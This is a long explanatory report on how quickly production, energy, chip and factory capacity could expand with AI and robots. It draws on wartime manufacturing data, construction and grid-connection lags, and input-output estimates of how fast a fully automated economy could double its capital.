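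Despite Waymo's good average record, California barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

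A software update can improve every car in the fleet within days, but a software fault also affects every car. A few incidents in one state can therefore stop a service nationwide, whereas a human driver who ignores a road closure loses only their own licence. Even with perfect software, Waymo could not provide more rides at once during rush hour than it has cars.

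## How fast has physical production risen when the pressure to produce was greatest?

During the Second World War, American factories nearly tripled their output of fighter planes each year, but US real GDP never grew by more than 19 percent in a year. The fastest-growing peacetime economies have grown by about 10 percent a year for a decade. One product can grow much faster than a whole economy because its makers can take workers, buildings and materials from other industries.

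### Single products

The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a product. For each case, it estimates the factor by which yearly production grew before and after the shock, where a factor of 1.25 means growth of 25 percent a year. The acceleration is the later factor divided by the earlier one.

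| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
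| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks accelerated production by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Rubber and drones fall outside this range. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even though the need was urgent. Japan had cut off nearly all natural rubber by April 1942, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, accelerated the least, but that figure is global. Production grew much faster in Ukraine, where it began in small workshops.

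With all six cases included, the range would be 1.2 to 4.7, which is too wide to help much with forecasting. The sample is also biased towards successes, because people remember the products whose output rose sharply.

The acceleration can also be misleading. US production of tanks and artillery shells accelerated equally, but each year tank production more than quadrupled while shell production rose by 70 percent. The growth rate after the shock is a better measure of how fast factories can expand, though the highest rates came where output started low. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had finished only one in 12 of the more than 300,000 aircraft it built between 1940 and the end of the war.

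### How wartime factories raised output

Much of the increase came from existing factories. The last American civilian car of the war left the production line on 10 February 1942. Gropman (1996) reports in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that carmakers then produced all of the army's trucks, 80 percent of tanks and tank parts, and more than half of all aircraft engines. Stopping car production also freed materials, because the industry had been using 80 percent of the country's rubber, 75 percent of its plate glass and 51 percent of its malleable iron.

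Factories also ran for longer. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, used monthly reports from aircraft plants to compare the hours people worked with the hours they would have worked had each plant kept a full crew day and night. Before the war, plants typically reached about 35 percent of that maximum, or 60 hours a week. By the end of 1942, the median plant reached 52 percent, or about 87 hours a week, and its production workers averaged nearly 50 hours each.

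Standard designs made mass production possible. Before the war, aircraft companies built planes almost by hand to each customer's specifications. During the war, the armed forces agreed to buy standard models and made any changes later, in separate modification centres. Manufacturers could then use interchangeable parts and arrange their machines in the order of the production steps. They could also have smaller feeder plants build whole sections, such as wing tips. The feeder plants' share of the working hours for each aircraft rose from 10 to 30 percent.

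The government took most of the financial risk. Its Defense Plant Corporation built factories and leased them to manufacturers, who might otherwise have gone into debt for plants that nobody would need after the war. Chrysler agreed in 1941 to make tanks in one of these factories, according to EBSCO. Another, the Dodge-Chicago plant, covered 6.3 million square feet (Smithsonian Magazine). Under most aircraft contracts, the government repaid the maker's costs and added a fixed fee. The War Production Board, which oversaw the effort, could also force any company to accept war orders.

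Even with all this support, aircraft plants began using new floor space only about nine months after the money was spent on it. Some of the money was also wasted. Locomotive factories switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and the government helped build plants that could never have obtained enough raw materials. An AI planner might have caught such mistakes sooner, but many arose because the army, the navy and the War Production Board disagreed about priorities, and better calculations would not have settled that.

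### How much do producers gain from practice?

Wartime factories also became cheaper to run as they gained experience. A learning curve describes the fall in unit cost or labour time as cumulative production grows. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a simple formula for it:

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

The exponent b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, and after ten doublings it is about 11 percent of its starting level.

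The standard example is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship that American yards built in the thousands. The first took about eight months in 1941, and the average later fell to about six weeks. The economist Peter Thompson found in 2001 that output per worker had risen mostly because the yards had much more capital, as *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) recounts. Economists had long attributed most of the saving in labour to practice. Thompson also found that part of the gain in speed came from lower quality, and some of the ships developed cracks in their hulls.

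Learning curves have two further problems. Cheap products sell better, so low costs may cause high production instead of the reverse. And production of most successful products grows steadily, so experience builds up along with time, and statisticians can't tell which of the two lowered costs. Wartime data help with both problems because the armed forces ordered what they needed for battle, and production rose and fell sharply.

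Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had fallen steeply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as output dropped, so the savings can't have come simply from making many cars at once.

Lafond and colleagues studied 152 monthly labour productivity series and cost data for more than 500 military products. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience making the product and half to a general trend over time, though the split varied widely between products. At Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, for instance, another researcher found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed.

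If the same split applied to robots, building them ten times faster would speed up only the half of the cost decline that comes from experience. The other half would continue at its usual pace unless AI also sped up its causes, which may include discoveries in other industries.

### Did the pressure make manufacturing more productive?

Ilzetzki found that aircraft plants already working at full stretch could still raise output substantially when they received extra orders. Simply comparing plants with more and fewer orders would be unreliable, because the armed forces gave more orders to plants they expected to deliver. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in military strategy. When the forces wanted more bombers, bomber plants received more orders whether or not they were efficient. The output of all other plants making the same type of aircraft can therefore stand in for the demand each plant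 faced.

A one percent increase in demand raised a plant's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year, and its total factor productivity (TFP) by a similar amount. Among plants that were using their equipment most heavily at the start of the war, the gain in output per hour was 60 percent larger than at other plants, and the gain in TFP was twice as large.

The busiest plants also changed how they worked. Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for mentions of new mass-production techniques, and found that nearly half of aircraft plants had adopted them by the end of the war. Only plants that had been busy from the start adopted more of these techniques as they gained experience. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on productivity, because newspapers may have written more about busy plants.

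Across US manufacturing as a whole, however, the economic historian Alexander Field finds that productivity fell. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) calculates that total factor productivity (TFP) declined by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that TFP fell by 5.1 percent a year during the war, from 1941 to 1945, so the same labour and capital would have produced 18 percent less by the end.

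Field blames sudden changes in what factories made. Shortages added to the problem, since firms hoarded materials and production kept stopping and starting.

Costs can fall for every product while overall productivity declines. Suppose a plant cuts the labour needed for a B-24 bomber from 100 units to 60, then switches to the larger B-29, which takes 300 units at first and 180 later. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the plant ends up using 60 units of labour for the equivalent of one B-24, so productivity is the same as before the switch. If a B-29 is worth only two B-24s, the plant uses 90 units, and productivity is a third lower. B-29s cost about three times as much as B-24s on average, but only the government bought them, so there is no market price from which to judge what they were worth.

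This uncertainty affects Field's own estimates, which adjust the value of munitions using consumer goods prices. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because both were largely peacetime years. But the 1948 capital stock included government plants built for the war, which added about a third to privately owned manufacturing capital. A plant designed to build bombers adds little to peacetime output, so part of the measured decline probably reflects unsuitable capital rather than worse methods. Some economists, including Robert Gordon, remain sceptical of Field's conclusion, but Rockoff calls the book behind it persuasive in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*.

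Field and Ilzetzki could both be right. Ilzetzki follows plants that keep making the same model, so the estimates leave out what the country lost each time a factory changed products. In a rush to build robots and power equipment, busy plants would probably improve quickly while the economy lost output as car factories and their suppliers switched over. Those losses might be easier to recover than in 1945, when the country soon stopped making most of the goods it had learned to make.

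### Solar panels in China

Output of some products has grown at wartime speed in peacetime, even though manufacturers then have to find willing buyers. According to China's industry ministry, the country's factories made solar panels with a total capacity of 182 gigawatts in 2021, 289 in 2022 and 499 in 2023. Output doubled about every 16 months, as fast as artillery shell production did after the invasion of Ukraine. State support helped, but most of the factories belonged to private companies competing for customers.

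Growth then dropped below 20 percent in 2024, when output was 588 gigawatts. Factories could have made many more panels, but buyers didn't want them at a price that covered the cost, and many manufacturers lost money.

Production of robots grows at very different rates depending on demand and how many are already being made. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every ten months, helped by Chinese firms that undercut an American rival's prices by more than 90 percent. Output of robotic arms, a much older product, was about 570,000 and was doubling only every eight years.

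### The American economy at war

The table shows US real GDP growth from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, which republishes official statistics.

| 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 percent | 8.8 percent | 17.7 percent | 18.9 percent | 17.0 percent | 7.9 percent | −1.0 percent |

Output rose by 64 percent in the three years to 1943, or about 18 percent a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in a little over four years. No other three-year period in the official series, which begins in 1930, comes close. Growth in even the best year was well below the 30 percent that counts as explosive.

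These figures may overstate how much more the country could produce. The yearly rates above imply growth of 92 percent between 1939 and 1944, but Gropman, using older statistics, reports 52 percent. Part of the gap probably comes from how statisticians price weapons. The government's defence price index, developed in the late 1970s, shows weapons getting cheaper during the war, so the same spending counts as more real output.

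At first, the economy could also grow by employing people who were out of work. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, although Ilzetzki considers the economy close to full employment by then. Once most of these people had jobs or were in uniform, growth had to come from longer hours, new equipment, higher productivity and people who had not previously sought paid work.

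Households got little of the extra output. Between 1940 and 1944, real GDP rose by about 75 percent, but consumer spending rose by only 11 percent and private investment fell by half. Government purchases increased more than sixfold. GDP fell by 11.6 percent in 1946, after the government stopped buying weapons.

### Catch-up growth

The longest periods of very fast growth have occurred in countries catching up with richer ones. The table gives rounded figures from national accounts for one of the fastest decades in each of three countries.

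| Country | Decade | Average growth per year | Share of GDP invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1961–1970 | about 10 percent | about a third |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | about 10 percent | about a third |
| China | 2002–2011 | about 11 percent | over 40 percent |

A simple calculation shows why such growth takes so much investment. If capital is to grow as fast as output, a country has to replace what wears out and add enough to keep up:

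share of output invested = (capital ÷ yearly output) × (growth rate + rate of wear)

In Jones and Tonetti's figures for the United States, the capital stock equals 2.5 years of output and depreciates by 5 percent a year. At that ratio, growth of 10 percent a year requires investing 37.5 percent of output, which is close to the share the three countries invested. Growth of 30 percent would require investing 87.5 percent, leaving only 12.5 percent of output for consumption.

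Investment was only part of the explanation, because firms in these countries could also buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had spent decades developing. South Korea's first large steelworks, for example, relied on Japanese equipment and advice. A leading economy has nobody to copy, so it has to develop new methods through its own trial and error.

The other advantage was a large supply of farm workers who could produce far more in industry. Suppose a farm worker produces one unit a year and a factory worker five, and 60 percent of workers are on farms. The average worker produces 2.6 units. If 2 percent of all workers move from farms to factories each year, average output rises by 0.08 units, or about 3 percent, without anyone getting better at either job. When only 10 percent are left on farms, the same movement adds 1.7 percent a year and can continue for only five more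 years.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu cites East Asian growth as a reason to take growth of 20 percent a year seriously. Clancy replies that a sudden influx of intelligence did not cause that growth. East Asia shows that a country can build factories, ports and power stations very fast for decades when it knows what to build. It is much weaker evidence about a world in which AI first has to invent the things worth building.

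### What machine workers would change

Human labour was scarce in all the wartime cases. The US armed forces took more than 12 million people while factories were trying to hire. In 1943 the median aircraft plant lost between 5 and 9 percent of its working hours to absence, depending on the month. Firms responded with bonuses, child care, buses and prize draws for perfect attendance. Denain and Rivière's estimates also assume that people manage and staff the factories throughout. If robots could do this work, factories could build their own workers, so the wartime growth rates are not an upper limit for an automated economy.

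Robots could also get more out of existing plants. A factory that ran 168 hours a week instead of 60 could produce up to 2.8 times as much with the same building and machines, if it could get the materials. If longer running hours halved the capital an economy needed per unit of output, growth of 30 percent would require investment of about 44 percent of output, or 50 percent if equipment also wore out twice as fast. China has invested at close to these rates. But a reduction that large is optimistic, because houses and roads don't produce more when factories run at night, and the robots would be additional capital.

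Other wartime delays had little to do with a shortage of workers. Synthetic rubber needed a new industry, aircraft plants waited months for floor space, and factories stood idle when materials ran out. Robots might shorten these delays by building faster, but manufacturers would first have to make enough of them.

Demand could also limit growth. In wartime the government bought whatever factories could make and rationed what was left for households. Chinese solar manufacturers had no such customer, and their growth slowed when buyers had enough panels. Firms in an automated economy could buy one another's robots and machine tools for years, but only if their owners expected people to want the eventual products. Households would also have to accept a small share of output, as Americans did during the war, while the rest went into new capital. That would be easier if output were already so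 large that even a small share made people richer.

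## How long do factories, power supply and chip plants take to build?

A factory can go from bare ground to trial production in eight months, but in many places a data centre has to wait five to ten years for a grid connection. AI and robots need factories, power and chips together, so whichever takes longest holds back the rest. The construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital producing anything. Long lags slow growth because a new factory can't help build the next one until it is running.

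### Process times, queues and permissions

Process time is how long the work takes when materials, machines and workers are available. For a foundation, it includes both pouring the concrete and the weeks the concrete takes to harden. A queue is the time a buyer waits because other customers ordered first. Permission covers planning approval, pollution permits, safety licences and the right to connect to the grid.

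Transformers, which raise or lower the voltage of electricity, show why the distinction matters. Customers wait two to three years for one on average, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Yet a factory can build a large transformer in about three months once it has the materials. Suppose a manufacturer finishes 100 transformers a year and already has orders for 225. A new customer waits 27 months for its turn and three more while its transformer is built, or 30 months in total. If a second manufacturer of the same size took over half the orders, the total would fall to less than 17 months. Adding more manufacturers could shorten the wait further, but not to less than three months unless they found a faster way to build a transformer.

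The table gives rough current figures. A company can order equipment while it applies for permits, so a project usually takes less time than the sum of the columns.

| | Physical work | Wait for equipment | Permission and grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or robot factory | 6–12 months in China, often longer in the West | months | up to 2 years in the West |
| Data centre | 1–2 years, or a few months in an existing building | 2–3 years for transformers, 1–2 for memory chips | up to 5–10 years |
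| Gas plant | 2–3 years | about 5 years for turbines | 1–2 years, plus any grid connection |
| Solar farm | about 1 year | months for panels, 2–3 years for transformers | several years |
| Nuclear plant | 5–6 years in China, about 10 in the US | several years, mostly during construction | 2–4 years for a US licence |
| Long transmission line | 2–3 years | 2–3 years for transformers | often 5–10 years or more |
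| Chip plant | 1.5 years in Taiwan, about 3 in the US, including some permits | 1 year or more for lithography machines | varies widely |

### Factories

Car factories are a good guide to robot factories because the assembly work is similar. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual there. Construction takes two years or more in most Western countries.

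The fastest example is Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which began trial production eight months after groundbreaking in January 2019. Other accounts say that Tesla built the plant in 168 days, but that figure counts only working days, from the construction permit to the finished building, and also comes to about eight months on the calendar. Tesla started delivering Shanghai-built cars to the public a year after groundbreaking.

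The same company took about 17 months to start production in Texas and about two years near Berlin. It built most of the German plant under provisional permits and received final environmental approval only in March 2022, just before the first deliveries. Because one company built all three plants with similar machinery, differences in technology can't explain much of the gap. Permits, working hours and the number of nearby builders and suppliers are more likely causes.

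Western manufacturers can avoid much of the delay by converting existing plants, which takes six to 10 months in the United States. Ford, for example, converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicle production in eight to 10 months.

Buildings probably wouldn't limit robot production for long. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year, about 600 times as many as in 2025, would take roughly 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them all at once would take about 40,000 workers, and the US construction industry alone employs around eight million. Running the plants would take another 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

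Parts could be a bigger problem. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027, because reducers need precise machining but no clean rooms. The shortage is therefore mostly a backlog that new suppliers could reduce. But robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each.

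### Power for data centres

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA, in its November 2026 outlook, expects them to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. That would raise their average draw from about 55 gigawatts to 114.

Much of the new demand is concentrated in a few places. The outlook covers 93 large AI data centres with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than current peak demand there, according to a Chinese news report on the same outlook (Eastmoney, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026).

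Data centres can be built quickly. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, doubling in less than a year. In 2024 the AI company xAI fitted out a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 chips in about four months. The local grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines, and local groups objected that it lacked pollution permits for them.

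Waiting for power is expensive because an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips. The IEA puts this at five to ten times the cost of a nuclear plant. If investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, leaving the data centre idle for a year costs them $4,000 to $5,000 per kilowatt. Owners can therefore afford to pay far more than usual for generators that arrive sooner.

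But higher prices don't immediately produce more generators. Builders can put up a gas plant in two or three years, but they may wait about five years for the turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post, notes that manufacturers are cautious about adding capacity. They have reason to be, since turbine orders collapsed after a boom in US gas plants around 2000.

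Many US developers plan to generate power on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, put the pipeline of on-site gas projects at 47 gigawatts, but only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, so one that uses a gigawatt needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generating equipment. Orders for this equipment lengthen the wait for turbines.

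*The Rise of AI*, by NCEA, a US think tank that favours natural gas, argues that the main obstacles to more power are institutional and regulatory. NCEA expects gas to meet most of the new demand within two to five years. The first claim seems only partly right, because there is also a queue for turbines, and faster permits would not make them arrive sooner.

Solar farms take about a year to build, and Chinese factories can already make more panels than customers want. But panels typically average about a fifth of their rated power, so supplying a steady gigawatt takes about five gigawatts of panels, roughly 100 square kilometres of land, and batteries for the night. A data centre with enough land could run on its own panels and avoid the grid. Otherwise, the transformers and grid connection usually take longer than the solar farm.

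Nuclear plants take much longer. Chinese builders usually need five to six years from pouring the first concrete to starting operation. The two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about 10 years to build after four years of licensing.

### Why grid connections take so long

Before a power plant or a large electricity user connects to the grid, engineers have to study how it would affect the rest of the system, and the grid company may have to build new lines. Building a long transmission line takes two or three years, but getting permission can take much longer. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to the US government in 2008 and started construction in 2023.

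Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. They include power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that the typical American power plant completed in 2023 took almost five years to go from connection request to commercial operation.

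These totals exaggerate how much new capacity is on its way. According to the same laboratory, only about 13 percent of the US generating capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024. Developers often apply at several sites and keep only the best one. When they withdraw, engineers may have to repeat their studies for the projects still waiting, so speculative applications also delay serious ones. Data centres add to the problem by reserving bigger connections than they need at first, because owners install servers gradually.

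The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the near term. Under a flexible connection, a data centre gets power sooner but must use less or switch to batteries when the grid is full. Much of the delay therefore comes from how grid companies share out their existing capacity. But the estimate is an upper limit, and growing demand would still require new lines.

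### Why chips are hard to scale

Chip plants take an average of 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Exyte, an engineering firm that builds them. Taiwanese builders get permits faster and work around the clock. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and began volume production in late 2024, after a shortage of skilled workers forced it to postpone the opening.

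A finished building also needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, and ASML delivers only a few dozen machines a year. Only the German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors, which must be smooth almost to the width of an atom. A rival would have to learn to make the mirrors, the light source and the rest of the machine before it could increase the supply.

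The plant then has to raise its yield, the share of its chips that work. Going from 30 to 80 percent gives it 2.7 times as many usable chips from the same number of wafers. Engineers raise yield by finding faults and adjusting hundreds of production steps. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the plant, so they may have to wait that long to see the full effect of changing an early step. Extra machines let them test more changes at once but don't make each test much faster.

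AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. According to the IEA, the leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much wafer capacity to produce as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new memory factory takes about two years to build, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

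Packaging, the last stage of production, held back the output of AI chips in 2025. It joins the processor to its memory through thousands of tiny connections. A mistake can ruin a working processor and all its memory, so manufacturers need to perfect the process before they expand it. Processors, memory and packaging are weak links, because extra capacity for one is useless without enough of the others.

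Chip production has nevertheless grown fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of this growth comes from better designs, which let the same plants produce more computing power, so this rate overstates how fast the industry can build new plants.

Spending has grown faster than the expected supply of working data centres. Five large technology companies planned to raise their investment by 75 percent in 2026, but the IEA barely changed its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 because energy equipment and chips were in short supply.

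### Can abundant energy make up for scarce chips?

China has abundant energy, but US export controls limit its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips it contained.

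They concluded that the site ran about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. One Ascend 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips do about 2.5 times as much as an H100. Horinger had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

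The gap has since grown. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a database page updated on November 27, 2026, puts that site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. By that figure, Horinger has 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and even the top of the range for Horinger would be less than a tenth.

By a rough calculation, more electricity wouldn't close the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's computers have a power capacity of 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Matching Colossus 2 at that efficiency would take about 3.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. China could supply that much power, but it would also need about 1.9 million Ascend 910C chips, more than twice as many as Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

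Total production shows a similar gap, so the difference between the two sites probably isn't just a result of China spreading its chips more widely. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

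Memory is Huawei's main constraint for now. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. By then, the weaker performance of its chips would matter more than its supply of memory.

Horinger is good evidence that electricity can't replace chips. It is weaker evidence about how long chip plants take to build, because export controls caused much of the shortage. A country that could buy every machine it wanted would catch up sooner.

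### Which delays could AI shorten?

AI could do most of the office work behind a permit within days. It could draft the application, check it against the rules and simulate how a new power plant would affect the grid, repeating the simulation within hours whenever another applicant withdrew. But some evidence takes time to collect. A survey of nesting birds has to wait for spring. Public consultations and court cases last as long as the law allows. Governments could shorten them, but better AI wouldn't settle whether residents should have to accept a power line past their homes.

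Faster permits speed up a project only if nothing else takes longer. An instant permit could save a decade on a transmission line that has its equipment ready and needs only the permit, but it wouldn't speed up a gas plant that is waiting for its turbines.

Robots could speed up construction by working day and night. Suppose a factory takes 12 months to build, with nine months of work at 50 hours a week and three months for letting concrete harden and testing the finished plant. Robots that worked at the same pace for 150 hours a week would do the nine months of work in three, so the factory would take six months. Even infinitely fast robots would need three months unless the methods changed. Builders can already avoid some of the waiting by making wall panels elsewhere while the foundations harden, and AI could find more such overlaps.

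Queues for turbines and transformers would shorten if the factories that make them ran for more hours, as aircraft plants did in the Second World War. Shortening the queues further would require new factories, and manufacturers fear that demand will collapse once they have built them. AI can't remove that fear, but governments could by promising to buy the output or paying for the factories, as the US government did during the war.

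AI could also help chip plants reach a good yield sooner by learning more from each test and choosing better ones. Suppose engineers now need eight rounds of changes, each taking three months to test, or two years in total. If they needed only four rounds with AI, the work would take one year, although each wafer would still spend three months in the plant.

Even with no queues and instant permits, a factory would take at least six months to build at today's pace of work, a gas plant two years and a chip plant about a year and a half. Robots working around the clock might halve some of these times. But people would have to build the factories that make the first large generation of these robots, at today's speed.

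## How fast could a fully automated economy double its physical capital?

Once machines can do both physical and office work, an economy can build more machines to do its work. Its growth depends on how quickly its factories, mines and power plants can produce more of themselves. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double about every ten months with today's production methods. Construction delays, costlier energy and some consumption would lengthen the doubling time to about two years, and several pessimistic assumptions together would lengthen it to more than four.

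### A two-industry example

The self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which an economy's capital can produce more of itself if people reinvest all output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines, and its machines need no operators. Each machine in the steelworks makes 15 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the machine shop makes one new machine a year from 5 tonnes of steel. Ten percent of all machines wear out each year.

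With 100 machines, the best split is 25 in the steelworks and 75 in the shop. The steelworks then makes 375 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for 75 new machines. Ten of those replace worn-out ones, so the economy gains 65, and its self-reproduction rate is 0.65 a year. Because this rate is continuous, the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.65 years, or about 13 months.

Any other split is slower. With 50 machines in each industry, the shop makes only 50 machines and 500 tonnes of steel go unused. If every machine ran twice as long each week, 100 machines would make 150 a year, and the rate would rise to 1.4 as long as wear depended on age rather than use.

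The same reasoning works for any number of industries:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. A records the materials used up per unit of output, such as 5 tonnes of steel per machine. B records the capital needed per unit of yearly output, such as one-fifteenth of a machine per tonne of steel. D records how much capital wears out. Output has to cover materials, replacements and new capital. In the example, the steelworks makes five tonnes of steel for each machine the shop makes. For each machine made in a year, the economy therefore needs one machine in the shop and 5/15 of a machine in the steelworks, or 4/3 in total. The equation becomes 1 = (0.1 + g) × 4/3, which again gives g = 0.65. With hundreds of industries, a computer finds the one mix in which they can all grow together at the maximum rate.

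### From two industries to 398

Binder solves this equation for the United States in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses the 2017 American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Other government data show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. Binder also includes public roads, water systems and power plants, which brings the total capital to about $34 trillion.

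The method has a good record over short periods. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected the country's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. This only modestly supports using the method here, because a fully automated economy would differ from today's far more than the 1950 economy differed from that of 1945.

Binder holds production methods fixed, so a tonne of steel takes the same ore, electricity and machinery as it did in 2017. The economy doesn't trade, and the only new inventions are those needed to replace workers. For every dollar an industry spends on physical labour each year, the model adds about 10 cents' worth of robots, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock replaces about four people who each cost $70,000 a year. For every dollar spent on labour of any kind, it adds about 5 cents' worth of data centres.

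The table gives the resulting growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| How long plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
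| Every hour of the week, without stops | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

The middle row is Binder's usual starting point. For manufacturing, it uses a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce in an emergency. Emergency hours are more plausible for robots than they were for human crews in the Second World War. If machines wore out in proportion to use, the rate of 0.79 would fall by only about 0.025.

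These rates are higher than the whole US economy could reach with its current mix of capital, much of which is housing, shops and offices that do little to produce more capital. US capital is worth about 2.5 years of output, so reinvesting everything would add 40 percent to the capital stock each year, or 35 percent after wear. Binder's fastest-growing economy shifts toward producing capital, with construction rising from 5 to 20 percent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 percent. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent, which is why a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing cuts the growth rate by less than half.

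The free-labour calculation gives similar results for other rich countries. Binder repeated it with coarser data for 18 of them, but set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because their capital figures looked unreliable. The other rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54. Drawing on growth theory, Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating all production would sharply raise growth by itself, whereas automating only research might not.

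### Could ore or energy run short?

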